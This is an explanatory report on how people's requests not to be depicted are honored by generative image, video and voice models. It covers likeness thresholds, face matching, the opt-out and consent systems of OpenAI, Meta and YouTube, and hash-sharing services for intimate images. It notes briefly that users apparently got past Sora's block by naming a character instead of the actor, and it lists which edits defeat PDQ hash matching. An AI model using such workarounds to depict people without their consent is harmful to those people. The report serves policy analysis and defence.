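# Honoring People's Requests Not to Be Depicted by Generative AI Models

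## What a request not to be depicted involves

Generative AI models produce new images, video or sound, usually from a written instruction called a prompt. Many can produce a recognizable likeness of a real person, meaning that person's face, body or voice, whether photographed, drawn or synthesized. A request not to be depicted asks the organizations that build or run these models to stop producing a particular person's likeness. Actors make such requests, as do targets of sexual deepfakes, who may have no public profile.

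People faked pictures of one another long before these models existed, with photo editors and later with face-swapping software. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, date the big change to 2022. In April, OpenAI released DALL-E 2, which turned a sentence into a near-photographic image, but it ran only on the company's servers and blocked celebrity names. In August, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion for anyone to download, with an explicit-content filter that users could easily switch off. Requests not to be depicted therefore have to reach two very different kinds of model. A hosted model runs on a company's servers, where the company can check what each user asks for. An open-weight model has weights, the numbers it learned in training, that anyone can download, run and modify.

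Bariach, Hogan and McBride (2024), in *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation*, reviewed court cases dating back to 1858 and concluded that a picture is a likeness if it sufficiently identifies someone and leaves viewers unsure whether it shows that person. No single trait decides this. One man sued the rapper Cardi B over an album cover that put his back tattoos on a model whose face was out of view. Software that checks only faces would not have flagged the cover.

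### The actor and the teacher

No single remedy will work for every request not to be depicted, as two hypothetical cases show. A film actor appears in thousands of photos in the training data of most image models, with her name in the captions, so a user who types her name gets her face. A schoolteacher appears in only a few photos online, on the school's website and in friends' posts, and typing her name into an image model produces a picture of someone else. But a pupil who uploads one of those photos can get a new picture of her in any setting he describes.

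The difference comes from how models learn. An image model trains on pictures paired with captions. In the most common design, called diffusion, the training program adds random noise to each picture, and the model learns to remove the noise, using the caption as a guide. After the model trains on enough pictures captioned with the same name, its weights link that name to a face. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's prompt. Video models learn in a similar way from captioned clips, and voice models from recordings paired with transcripts.

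In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated how many photos of a person a model must train on before it can imitate them. They studied older versions of Stable Diffusion, whose training data is public. For 400 celebrities and 400 politicians, they counted each person's photos in the data, generated 1,000 images per person and measured how closely the generated faces resembled the real ones. Resemblance stayed near zero for people with few photos and then jumped. In two of the models the jump came at about 364 photos for celebrities and 234 for politicians; in a third, trained on a larger dataset, it came at 527 and 369. Human raters agreed with the estimated cutoff for celebrities 82.5% of the time. The estimate treats every photo as equally useful, but some are less useful than others. Only 6 of one celebrity's 706 photos showed her alone,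 and the model imitated her badly. Newer models may need fewer photos, and outsiders can't repeat the count where developers keep their training data private. Still, the actor has far more photos than any of these cutoffs, and the teacher has far fewer.

Different spellings of a name also make a request harder to carry out. One dataset has only 172 photos of Thandiwe Newton under that spelling, but the model depicted her well because another 12,177 are under "Thandie". A company that removed only the photos labeled "Thandiwe" would have missed nearly all of them, and one that blocked only that spelling in prompts would still have allowed the other.

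None of this counting protects the teacher, because the user can supply her face. A reference image is a photo that a user supplies so that the model will reproduce the person in it. Bariach and colleagues use the term "indexical sufficiency" for a model's ability to produce a specific person from its training alone. A model has this ability for the actor, whose name is enough, but not for the teacher. Someone must add her, either through a reference image or by training a small add-on to an open-weight model. Kamachee and colleagues point to DreamBooth, a 2022 technique that does this training with three to five photos of a person, as the step that extended sexual deepfakes from celebrities to anyone with a few pictures online.

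In 2024 Bariach and colleagues thought that reference images gave limited control because such systems mostly altered the picture around the face. That is no longer true. Ren (2026), in *Consent as Continuing Governance*, gave ChatGPT one ordinary photograph of the author and got back a new photorealistic portrait. Google's developer guide *Nano Banana image generation* includes an example that turns a single photo of a man into a profile portrait, and it states that the newest model can keep the resemblance of up to four people in one piece of work. Google does not let that model fetch photos of real people through web search, so typing the teacher's name won't retrieve her staff portrait. But according to heise online's *Google Photos & Nano Banana 2*, users can let the image model draw on their own photo collections to make pictures of people close to them. Only the collection's owner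 has to give permission, and the people in the photos may never hear of it.

### Where a request can take effect

A request can act at five points between the first training photo and the finished picture on a website, and different organizations control them.

| Point | Who controls it | For the actor | For the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer and whoever compiled the dataset | Removing her photos keeps the next model from learning her face | Almost nothing to remove |
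| Weights | The developer; after an open release, anyone with a copy | Editing can weaken the link between her name and her face | No link to edit |
| Prompt and reference image | The company that runs a hosted model | The company can refuse her name and photos of her | The company must recognize her in an uploaded photo |
| Output | The company that runs a hosted model | A check can compare the finished image with her face | The same check works, if the company holds a photo of her |
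| Sites where people post | Social networks and model-sharing sites | The site can remove images and add-ons | The site can remove them too, usually after she finds them |

As the teacher's column shows, every measure that could help her depends on recognizing her face, so she has to give a company the likeness she wants it not to use. Cleaning the data or editing the weights (concept erasure, which researchers have tested mostly on celebrities) helps the actor but isn't enough. Anyone can upload her photo as easily as the teacher's, so she also needs measures that recognize her face.

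Timing matters as much as control. Removing photos from a dataset does not change models already trained on it. Taking down a post can prevent some harms but comes too late for others. Bariach and colleagues distinguish harms that need an audience, such as political deception, from those that begin when someone makes the image, as with sexual pictures. Removing a sexual picture from a site after a week limits the second kind of harm but does not prevent it.

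With an open-weight model, the two checks in the middle of the table depend on whoever runs the copy. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen image models in March 2026 with 1,809 prompts about celebrities, fictional characters and logos. The three open-weight models, which ran on the researchers' own machines, refused none. All eleven hosted models refused some, from about 1% for Stability AI's to about half for Amazon's Titan Image G2. These were general safeguards, so the figures don't measure how well anyone honors an individual's request, but they do show which models have a working safeguard that such a request could be added to.

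The test also offers some evidence on whether blocking the actor's name would help. The three strictest hosted models refused about 80% of prompts that contained a name, and most of the named prompts they accepted were for logos. When a prompt only described the subject, the same models refused between a half and a fifth as often. Across all fourteen models, however, descriptions produced a recognizable celebrity only 7 to 8% of the time. Some of the descriptions were vague, and the software that judged the images made a fair number of mistakes, so a determined user might do better. Still, blocking the actor's name removes the easiest way to generate her face. Blocking the teacher's name would not protect her, and it would inconvenience everyone who shares it.

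### Who has to act first

Any rule about depiction needs a default for people who have said nothing. An opt-out rule allows a person to be depicted until they object, while an opt-in rule requires their agreement first. The choice drew public attention in October 2025, when OpenAI announced an opt-in policy for its video app Sora that gives artists, performers and individuals the right to decide whether and how Sora simulates them (Michigan Public, 2025). The performers' union SAG-AFTRA had pressed for the change. Its director, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, argued that rightsholders could not feasibly find every use of their material, which is the main argument against opt-out rules. The teacher is in a worse position than they are because she has no union or agent to search for her.

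Companies need to recognize people under both opt-in and opt-out policies. An opt-out company keeps a list of people it won't depict, and a mistaken match wrongly blocks a picture. An opt-in company keeps a list of people who have agreed to be depicted and must work out whether an uploaded face belongs to one of them. If it makes a mistaken match, it depicts someone without their consent.

Consent is also rarely a plain yes or no. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) describes voice actors who resist unlimited use of their voices because it directly reduces their income. Ren treats permission as limited in scope and time, so the actor might license her face for one film poster and withdraw the license a year later.

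Ren also tested whether AI systems distinguish a person's permission from other records about an image. Five chatbots received a picture of Ren and a rule that using a real person's likeness requires that person's valid authorization. They then had to allow or block a fictional company's request to use the picture in a skincare advertisement. With no license on file, they allowed it in 0 of 29 runs. They allowed it in 5 of 30 runs when the prompt also included a record of where the image came from, and in 8 of 30 when that record named the company as the image file's copyright holder. All 13 wrong approvals involved the AI-generated portrait of Ren. This pilot used only one face, so it shows that the error happens but provides little evidence of how often. The error still matters for the teacher, because an image of her can be labeled as synthetic and still depict her.

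### How software recognizes a face

Checking an uploaded photo or a finished image against a list of people usually relies on a face embedding, a list of numbers that a program computes from a face so that photos of the same person lie close together. To compare two faces with embeddings $a$ and $b$, the program often uses their cosine similarity:

$$s = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

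The score $s$ is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. The operator picks a match threshold $t$, and the software treats the faces as one person whenever $s \ge t$. The software can wrongly accept two different people as one (a false match) or fail to connect two images of the same person (a missed match). NIST (2019), the US standards agency that tests face recognition software, measures both errors as rates. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the software wrongly accepts.

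Suppose a company stores the teacher's embedding and then checks ten images against it. Five show her and score 0.82, 0.74, 0.66, 0.58 and 0.41. The other five show other people and score 0.52, 0.47, 0.33, 0.20 and 0.08.

| Threshold | Images of the teacher caught | Images of her missed | Other people wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.40 | 5 | 0 | 2 |

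No threshold classifies all ten correctly, because her lowest-scoring image scores below two of the strangers. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A better embedding model can reduce both. Verma and colleagues dropped one early candidate because it did poorly at telling apart people within some demographic groups.

Good face recognition software makes few errors on good photos. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that one algorithm, which ranked 112th on photos taken at borders, missed 1.08% of true matches at a false match rate of one in a million. Generated images are likely to be harder to match, especially drawings or half-turned faces. False matches also increase as the list of protected people grows.

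### The size of the task

One person's request has to hold for every model that could depict them. With $P$ people, $M$ model families, $V$ current versions of each and $T$ types of media, the number of separate cases is

$$P \times M \times V \times T$$

Ten thousand people, twenty model families, three versions of each and three media (images, video and voice) make 1.8 million cases. Three versions per family is realistic, since Google's developer guide lists five Nano Banana models available at once. According to the guide, Google has also shut down Imagen, the older line that Hoag and colleagues were still testing in March. If Google had honored the actor's request only in Imagen's weights, that protection would have been lost in the shutdown.

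The formula overstates the work when a company checks prompts and outputs outside the model, because it can run the same check for every version of the model. Hoag and colleagues found that models from the same provider refused at similar rates, which suggests that some already share safeguards. But developers have to redo edits to the weights for each new model. The formula understates the work for open-weight models. Civitai, a site where people share modified models, reported that its users trained 446,000 add-ons there in 2024.

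Anyone who wants to honor requests at this scale has to establish who is asking, who is depicted, and whether anyone obeyed the request. An email sent in the name of the actor's agent may come from a rival or a prankster, and the teacher has no agent for a company to check with. A face that matches the teacher's may belong to her sister. Neither woman can see what strangers generate in private, and a failed attempt to generate the actor's likeness is weak evidence that anyone honored her request. In Hoag and colleagues' test, models depicted celebrities less often than any other category, although they refused those prompts less than almost any others. The researchers could not tell whether developers had removed celebrities from the training data, altered the faces afterwards, or done nothing, in which case vague prompts would explain the result. Even when a model refused a prompt, it returned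 only a content moderation error with no reason.

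## Opt-out lists and likeness tools run by single companies

OpenAI, Meta and YouTube have each given people some control over AI depictions of themselves. OpenAI opened an opt-out list for public figures and later ran a video app that required a person's agreement before depicting them. Meta let its users depict anyone with a public Instagram account until that person changed a setting. YouTube's tool searches new uploads for people who have signed up, but it doesn't restrict generation. Each system covers only its own company's service, so someone who wants to be covered by all of them would have to deal with each company separately.

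### OpenAI's list for public figures

For years the actor did not need to ask OpenAI for anything, because the company tried to stop its DALL-E image models from depicting any public figure, whether or not the person minded. But this also meant that someone who wanted a cartoon of a president for a history lesson was refused.

The default changed on March 25, 2025, when OpenAI began replacing DALL-E in ChatGPT with an image generator built into its GPT-4o model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), which covers the model's risks and safeguards, describes the generator as able to make photorealistic pictures and transform images that users supply. The programmer Willison highlighted the passage on public figures in *Introducing 4o Image Generation*. OpenAI would no longer block images of adult public figures, but those who objected could opt out. It still blocked photorealistic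 images of public figures who are minors, as well as material such as erotica and hateful imagery. OpenAI justified the change by pointing to educational, historical, satirical and political uses.

Both rules applied for a short time because OpenAI released the new generator gradually. A prompt with the actor's name could work or fail depending on which model handled it, and Willison noticed that ChatGPT didn't show users which model had made a picture. OpenAI later added a note to images made with DALL-E.

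Joanne Jang, who led work on model behavior at OpenAI, explained the opt-out list in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, on the blog Reservoir Samples. If a company blocks depictions of public figures, someone must decide who counts as one. Jang did not want OpenAI's staff to judge who was "important enough", so the company would let anyone its models could depict decide whether to opt out. This is a good argument against employees drawing up a list of famous people, since fame has no natural cutoff. It doesn't explain why silence should count as permission, because an opt-in list would also spare the staff that judgment. To justify that default, Jang made the broader claim that companies notice the harms of a permissive rule more readily than the jokes, ideas and uses that a strict rule prevents.

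Jang wrote of "anyone who can be depicted", but OpenAI's published instructions were narrower. In *Creating images and videos in line with our policies*, last updated in July 2025, OpenAI invited "public figures" to use a web form if they did not want the model to generate them. The actor qualifies under either wording, but neither helps the teacher, because the model generates a stranger's face when given the teacher's name. One reader asked about "normal" figures in a comment under Jang's post.

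For people like the teacher, OpenAI relied on a rule that forbids users to edit an image of a real person without that person's explicit consent. The pupil who uploads her photo breaks the rule, but she can't register her face anywhere to stop him. OpenAI also didn't describe any step in which users prove that the person in an uploaded photo has agreed.

It is unclear whether the list still works in the same way. OpenAI's *Usage policies*, as they stood in October 2025, prohibited some uses of a person's photorealistic image or voice without consent. In 2026 OpenAI replaced the image generator again and described the new safeguards in its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*. The company checks the prompt, any uploaded image and the finished picture against its policies, and counts deepfakes of real people as violations. Neither system card mentions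 the opt-out list, so a public figure who read only those documents wouldn't know to ask for it, though it may well still be running.

OpenAI also did not say in any of these documents how many people have joined the list, how long an application takes, or how the software recognizes someone on it. The tests in the system cards measure how often the filters stop prohibited images, such as sexual or violent ones, but not whether a listed person stays out of ordinary pictures.

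OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* describes a second route, for personal information in ChatGPT's answers. Anyone can apply, with or without an account, including the teacher. She would have to supply proof of identity, links to the chats where her details appeared, and reasons why the information is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or out of date. OpenAI then weighs her privacy against other interests, such as freedom of expression, and may refuse. The procedure suits text, such as a wrong address or an old accusation in an answer she can link to, but it works badly for images because the pupil's chat is private and she has no link to send.

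### Sora and permission in advance

OpenAI took the opposite approach to likeness in Sora 2, a video model with sound that it released on September 30, 2025, alongside an app with a public feed. Users could capture their own face and voice as a "cameo", later renamed a "character". In *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), OpenAI promised that only the person depicted would decide who could use their character, and that they could withdraw access at any time. That person could also see and delete any video containing the character, including other users' unposted drafts, and could set conditions on how the character appeared, such as always wearing a fedora. OpenAI also said it took measures to block depictions of public figures, except through characters.

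This was a much stronger tool than the image list. People with a Sora character could see how their likeness was used and stop individual uses, whereas people on the image list can't see what users make. The Sora tool also suited the teacher as well as the actor, because it started from a captured face rather than a famous name. But it protected people only if the model refused to depict everyone who had not given permission, and within about two weeks the model had failed to do that for a well-known actor.

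The actor Bryan Cranston told his union, SAG-AFTRA, that Sora 2 users had generated his voice and likeness without his consent. In a joint statement quoted in Combs's *OpenAI promises stronger protection on Sora 2 after Bryan Cranston complains* (October 2025), OpenAI "expressed regret for these unintentional generations" and said it had strengthened its safeguards for people who had not opted in. Cranston, two large talent agencies and an association of agents also signed the statement.

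Press accounts disagreed about what the default had been. According to the joint statement, OpenAI had required opt-in for voice and likeness from the start, whereas Michigan Public described the opt-in policy as something the company had announced. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI tightens guardrails around celebrity deepfakes after pressure from Bryan Cranston* described the promised protection as covering people who had opted out. Creative Artists Agency (CAA) and United Talent Agency had acted on the same understanding. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2* that they opted their clients out of Sora 2 about a week before the King pause described below. The launch document supports OpenAI's version. But an opt-in policy does little for an actor whose face appears anyway, so the two defaults must have looked alike to the agencies.

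OpenAI did not explain how users had got past the block or what it changed afterwards. Users may have asked for the role instead of the actor. A request for Walter White would produce Cranston's face without using his name, much as descriptions sometimes got past the name filters in Hoag and colleagues' test. The check on generated speech that OpenAI described at launch could also miss imitated voices, because it scanned transcripts, which don't reveal whose voice spoke the words. OpenAI separately blocked prompts for music that imitates living artists.

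Dead people had no way to opt in, and Sora's users depicted them freely. Biometric Update's *OpenAI puts more guardrails on celebrity likenesses after Cranston leads pushback* describes videos of Princess Diana, Kurt Cobain, Malcolm X and Martin Luther King Jr., including one of King stealing from a grocery store. After King's daughter, Bernice A. King, objected, OpenAI paused all depictions of him in mid-October 2025. It issued a joint statement with his estate saying that there are strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures, but that public figures and their families should ultimately have control over their likenesses. Estates and authorized representatives could now ask OpenAI to keep a person out of Sora cameos.

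Sora had an opt-in rule for the living and an opt-out rule for the dead. Quiroz-Gutierrez pointed out that OpenAI had not explained how it would separate public figures from historical ones, or whether each family would have to make its own request. The A.V. Club's *You can't make "disrespectful" videos of Martin Luther King Jr. in Sora* reported, citing an anonymous source, that no formal process for opting out existed. King's estate had an established organization behind it and a daughter with a public platform. A family without either would have had to find out that the rule existed and work out whom to write to.

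Before the app closed, OpenAI loosened its rule for living people in one respect. Under *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), published in March, users could upload photos of family and friends and turn them into videos if they attested that everyone shown had consented. OpenAI filtered these videos more strictly than characters, and images of children more strictly still. But the evidence of consent was now the uploader's word, so the teacher's pupil could simply make the attestation. OpenAI described no way for the person in the photo to be notified or to see the result, although people who had made a character of themselves could still see and delete videos that used it.

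The Sora app and website closed on April 26, 2026, and OpenAI set September 24 as the end date for developers' access to the model. In *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, OpenAI told users how to export their videos and said it would then permanently delete the data associated with their use. It did not mention moving anyone's permissions or refusals to another product. The settings an actor had chosen, or the request an estate had sent to OpenAI, were tied to a service that lasted less than seven months.

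### Meta's use of Instagram accounts

On July 7, 2026, Meta released the image model Muse Image in its Meta AI assistant. Users could tag any adult's public Instagram account to put that person in a generated picture. According to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent*, Meta did not notify people when someone generated their likeness, and those who objected had to find a setting and turn it off.

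The feature supplied the link between the teacher's name and face that image models lack. If her account was public, a pupil needed only her username and no longer had to save and upload a picture.

An account is also a convenient way to identify who is refusing. Meta already knew which account belonged to whom, so people could object by changing a setting, without submitting a photo. But the setting covered only their own accounts. If the teacher had turned the feature off, her choice would not have applied to any photos of her on the school's account or a friend's. She also had little reason to look for the setting, since nobody told her when a picture of her appeared.

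Meta at first defended the feature, telling Axios that it had protections against violent, sexual or defamatory images of real people. Those protections do not address the teacher's more ordinary complaint, that she does not want pupils making any pictures of her. CAA demanded documented consent, and the advocacy group Public Citizen called the feature an invasion of privacy. SAG-AFTRA posted opt-out instructions for its members and all Instagram users.

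Meta withdrew the feature on Friday, July 10, three days after launch. In *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*, Bueno Rebolledo and Dey quoted the company as saying that it had meant to give people control over whether others could use their public content, and that the feature had "missed the mark". SAG-AFTRA, which had called anything short of a clear and conspicuous opt-in unacceptable, welcomed the decision. The withdrawal shows that organized pressure can change a company's default. Three days was too short to learn how well the opt-out worked, including how many people found the setting and whether it blocked every tag. Meta also withdrew only the use of public accounts. Muse Image accepts photos as input, so a user who had saved the teacher's picture could presumably still supply it.

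### YouTube's search for enrolled people

YouTube started from the other end, with videos that people have already posted. It announced its likeness detection tool in December 2024 with CAA, and the two companies modeled it on Content ID, YouTube's older system for comparing uploads with registered copyrighted recordings. By YouTube's own account, the process for faces runs as follows:

1. An adult opens the settings for their channel, agrees to a biometric search and proves their identity with a government ID and a short selfie video. The check can take up to five days.
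2. YouTube builds a template of the face from the selfie video and from the person's own uploads.
3. The software searches each newly uploaded video once for faces that match an enrolled person's template.
4. Possible matches go into a review list, which the person can filter by number of views or by the uploader's number of subscribers.
5. For each video, the person asks for removal on privacy grounds, files a copyright request if the video reuses their own footage, or moves it to an archive and leaves it online.
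6. YouTube's staff review removal requests and email the outcome.

The search skips videos posted before the person enrolled (Rijo, 2026, *Likeness detection*), so it won't find older fakes. It also can't always tell which of the faces it finds are synthetic. YouTube warns that the list may contain real clips of the person, which its privacy rules don't allow it to remove, and that the search will miss some altered videos. People can still report those by hand if they find them.

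A match doesn't guarantee removal. Music Business Worldwide's *You can now make takedown requests for AI-generated YouTube videos* lists the factors YouTube adopted in 2024, including whether the video is realistic, whether viewers can uniquely identify the person, whether the uploader disclosed that it is synthetic, and whether it is parody or satire. YouTube also considers whether the video shows a well-known person committing a crime or endorsing a product or candidate. A crude cartoon of the actor would probably stay up, while a realistic video of her recommending a diet pill would be a strong case for removal.

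YouTube first gave its likeness detection tool to a few large creators, including MrBeast, and in October 2025 opened it to members of its Partner Program, who earn money from their videos. In March 2026 it added a pilot for officials, political candidates and journalists, and repeated in *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* that it would protect parody and satire, even of world leaders. In April it added talent agencies and the performers they represent. In May it opened the tool to everyone over 18, and according to Android Authority's *YouTube will now help you catch AI clones of yourself* (2026), it treats virtually any eligible user as a creator. The teacher can therefore enroll if the tool is available in her country. Her pupils cannot if they are under 18, although the software scans children's faces in uploads while it looks for enrolled adults. YouTube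 says it discards those scans immediately.

YouTube changed its complaint process in August 2026, and a match can now lead to a "likeness claim", which can block a video completely. Rijo's *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (2026) lists four grounds for contesting a claim: the person gave explicit consent, the video is parody, satire or in the public interest, it contains no AI alteration, or the person doesn't appear in it. The uploader can see whose likeness the claim concerns and who filed it, who may be a representative. According to Social Media Today, a claim doesn't count as a strike against the channel, so a malicious claim can block a video but doesn't bring the channel closer to removal.

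Rijo observed that YouTube did not disclose how many disputes succeed, how long they take, or whether a person reviews each one. Creators had complained in November 2025 that YouTube rejected other kinds of appeals within minutes, too fast for a careful review.

The only public evidence about use is YouTube's statement to Axios, in *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (March 2026), that creators had flagged relatively few videos for removal over the previous year. Amjad Hanif, YouTube's vice president of creator products, said most of what they found was "fairly benign or additive to their overall business". He gave no numbers in the report. His explanation is plausible for the people then enrolled, who make a living from attention and may welcome a fan's clip. But the review list also contained real footage that the privacy process can't remove, which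 alone would lower the share of matches leading to a request. The list also didn't include fakes that the software missed.

We also can't infer much about the teacher from the remark. She has no business that a fake video could add to, and YouTube opened the tool to people like her only after Hanif spoke. A low removal rate among popular video creators is weak evidence of how often private people would want a video taken down.

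Until December 2026, YouTube's likeness detection tool matched only faces. The company had been discussing other kinds of likeness since at least September 2025, when Hanif raised the idea in Axios' *YouTube expands likeness detection to all creators* (2025). On December 4, 2026, it began to release a version that detects AI imitations of singing voices. Diab (2026), in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*, describes it as a tool for artists and their representatives, who can request removal or leave a song up. Flynn (2026) reported in *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music* that they can't yet earn money from what the tool finds, unlike copyright holders using Content ID. Stout, in *Made on YouTube 2026*, said detection of speaking voices was also due before the end of 2026. The singing-voice tool is too new to have a record of use.

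YouTube's likeness tool searches only videos uploaded to YouTube. Enrolling would not stop a user from giving the teacher's photo to an image or video generator, even one made by Google, which owns YouTube. The search catches many of the fakes that matter to the actor, whose imitators usually want an audience. It misses fakes that pupils share only in a group chat, and the teacher's worst case may be a video like that, seen by thirty people and never posted publicly.

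### The systems side by side

The table separates the different rules that OpenAI applied within Sora, since the default there depended on who was depicted and how.

| System | Default | Identifier | Coverage | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E block (until 2025) | No depiction | Not described | Public figures | None needed if the block worked |
| OpenAI's opt-out list (from March 2025) | Depiction until the person objects | Web form; matching method not described | Public figures whom the model can depict from a prompt | OpenAI stops generating the person |
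| Sora characters (September 2025 to April 2026) | No depiction until the person agrees | Captured face and voice | Anyone who made a character; measures to block other public figures | Withdraw access; see and delete videos |
| Sora, historical figures (rule announced October 2025) | Depiction until a representative objects | Request from an estate or representative | Dead public figures | OpenAI blocks the person |
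| Sora, uploaded photos (2026, until closure) | Depiction if the uploader attests consent | None from the person depicted | People in users' photos | Report the video |
| Muse Image tagging (July 7 to 10, 2026) | Depiction until the account holder objects | Instagram account | Adults with public accounts | Turn off the setting |
| YouTube likeness detection (from 2025) | No search until the person enrolls | Face; singing voice for artists from December 2026 | New YouTube uploads | Removal request or a claim that can block the video |

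## Hash-sharing systems for intimate images

A person shown in a sexual picture can already reach many companies with one request, using StopNCII.org for adults or Take It Down for people who were under 18 when the picture was taken. (NCII stands for non-consensual intimate images, whether real or synthetic.) Both services turn the picture into a short code, called a hash, and share only the code with companies, which look for matching uploads.

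### From one device to many companies

SWGfL, a British online safety charity, developed StopNCII.org with Meta. Suppose the pupil has made a sexual picture of the teacher and she has a copy. According to *How StopNCII.org Works* and the service's *FAQ*, she would go through these steps:

1. She selects the picture on her phone or computer.
2. The site computes the hash on her device. The picture never leaves it, and she can delete it afterwards.
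3. She submits the hash and receives a case number and a PIN. She can send up to 20 hashes at a time.
4. SWGfL stores the hash and sends it to the participating companies, including any that join later.
5. Each company compares the hash with pictures that users upload to its public services. If one matches, the company checks the post against its own rules and decides whether to remove it.
6. She can use the case number and PIN to see whether a company has blocked the picture, or to withdraw the case.

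SWGfL's hash-sharing service accepts nude or partly nude deepfakes if the person shown has a copy. Only that person can submit the image, so a colleague who finds it first would have to tell them about it. SWGfL protects their privacy by not keeping names or email addresses with a case, but this means it can't recover a lost PIN, which they need to withdraw the case. Even after a withdrawal, companies that have already acted on the hash may continue enforcing their own rules against the image.

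Take It Down works in much the same way. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US nonprofit, runs it for nude or sexual images of people under 18, including people who are now adults. According to a June 2026 handout (NCMEC, 2026), the user answers a few questions, selects the file and gets a hash, which goes to participating companies. Because users are anonymous, NCMEC can't tell them whether a company found their picture. Neither service covers encrypted messages, so neither can help with a picture that stays in the pupils' encrypted group chat.

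By November 2025, StopNCII.org had handled more than 785,000 cases and was protecting 2 million images, 97% more than a year earlier, according to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025). Take It Down received more than 130,000 submissions covering over 273,000 images and videos in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. These figures measure use of the services, and neither operator published alongside them how often companies found a match or removed anything.

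Neither operator gave a total for participating companies. ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, lists Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and Microsoft among StopNCII.org's partners, and Bluesky joined in November 2025. Google has also joined, according to Engadget's *Google will upgrade its revenge porn defenses*. NCMEC reports that 78 companies use its hash list of child sexual abuse material, but that list is separate from Take It Down's.

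### How PDQ compares two pictures

StopNCII.org uses two hashing methods for photos, PDQ and PhotoDNA. Both produce perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses a picture. Microsoft licenses PhotoDNA under restrictions, so independent researchers have had little chance to test it. Facebook published PDQ's code in 2019, and several teams have tested it since.

*PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019) describes how PDQ turns a picture into a hash. PDQ first shrinks the picture by averaging small blocks of it. It then uses a formula called the discrete cosine transform to describe the shrunken picture as a mixture of light and dark wave patterns, and keeps the strengths of 256 of them in a 16-by-16 grid. It writes a 1 for each strength above the median and a 0 for the others. The resulting 256 bits record the picture's coarse layout and contain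 nothing about who is in it.

To compare two hashes $a$ and $b$, a program counts the positions where their bits differ. This count is the Hamming distance:

$$d(a,b) = \sum_{i=1}^{256} |a_i - b_i|$$

Identical hashes have a distance of 0. The hashes of unrelated pictures match on about half their bits by chance, so their distance averages 128. PDQ's documentation, quoted on pkg.go.dev, recommends treating two pictures as the same if their distance is 31 or less, meaning that at most about one bit in eight differs.

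A shortened hash of 32 bits shows how this works. At one bit in eight, the threshold would be 4.

| Picture | Hash | Distance from the original | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1011 0010 1100 0101 0110 1001 1010 0011 | 0 | |
| Same picture, saved again at lower quality | 1011 0010 1000 0101 0110 1101 1010 0011 | 2 | Match |
| Different picture | 0111 1000 1010 1001 0101 0101 1001 0101 | 16 | No match |

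In the second row, resaving the picture pushed one pattern just below the median and another just above it. Distances are usually even because when one bit changes from 1 to 0, another has to change from 0 to 1 to keep the numbers of 1s and 0s equal.

### Which edits escape the match

In *Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques*, McKeown and Buchanan (2023) edited 250,000 Flickr photos in seven ways and measured the distance between each copy's hash and the original's. They reported distances as fractions, which the table converts to bits.

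| Edit | Average distance (of 256 bits) | Does the average copy match at 31? |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy JPEG compression | 2 | Yes |
| Enlarging by half | 6 | Yes |
| Shrinking to a 96-pixel thumbnail | 18 | Yes |
| Small watermark in a corner | 26 | Yes, but many copies don't |
| Cropping 5% from each side | 83 | No |
| Adding a 30-pixel black border | 101 | No |
| Mirroring | 127 | No |

Copies that websites and phones have only recompressed or resized stay well within the matching threshold. The hash of a mirrored copy is as far from the original's as an unrelated photo's would be, though a person would recognize the copy at once. Dalins and colleagues found the same pattern in 225,887 images from child exploitation cases. After a change of file format, 99.96% of copies still matched. Cropping less than 5% of the picture was enough to prevent a match, and adding a large opaque logo caused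 just over half of the copies to go undetected.

Hash matching works well against people who repost a file unchanged, but badly against anyone who deliberately edits it. StopNCII.org warns users that cropping an image or adding a filter may prevent a match, and tells them to submit the edited version separately. It also tells people who have only a screenshot to remove any border first, which is sensible given the distance of 101.

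Some of these gaps can be fixed. McKeown (2025), in *Beyond Hamming Distance*, found that PDQ's bits change in a regular pattern when someone mirrors a picture, so a comparison that accounts for this pattern recognizes mirrored copies without changing the stored hashes. Cropping is harder to fix. When Dalins and colleagues stored extra hashes for rotated and flipped versions of each picture, the closest hash was still about 57 bits from the cropped copy's hash on average. A threshold near 60 would catch many of those copies but also raise the risk of matching unrelated pictures.

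At the usual threshold, the risk of unrelated images matching is low. McKeown and Buchanan compared about 50 million random pairs of Flickr photos and found an average distance of 128 bits with a standard deviation of about 8, which puts the threshold nearly twelve standard deviations below the average. The closest pair differed by only 10 bits, but those photos may have been near-identical shots, because the researchers had removed only exact duplicate files. Intimate pictures probably match by mistake somewhat more often than holiday photos, since they tend to share poses and framing. Dalins and colleagues found that some hash bits in their police images leaned toward 0 or 1, which they attributed to images of one kind having features in common.

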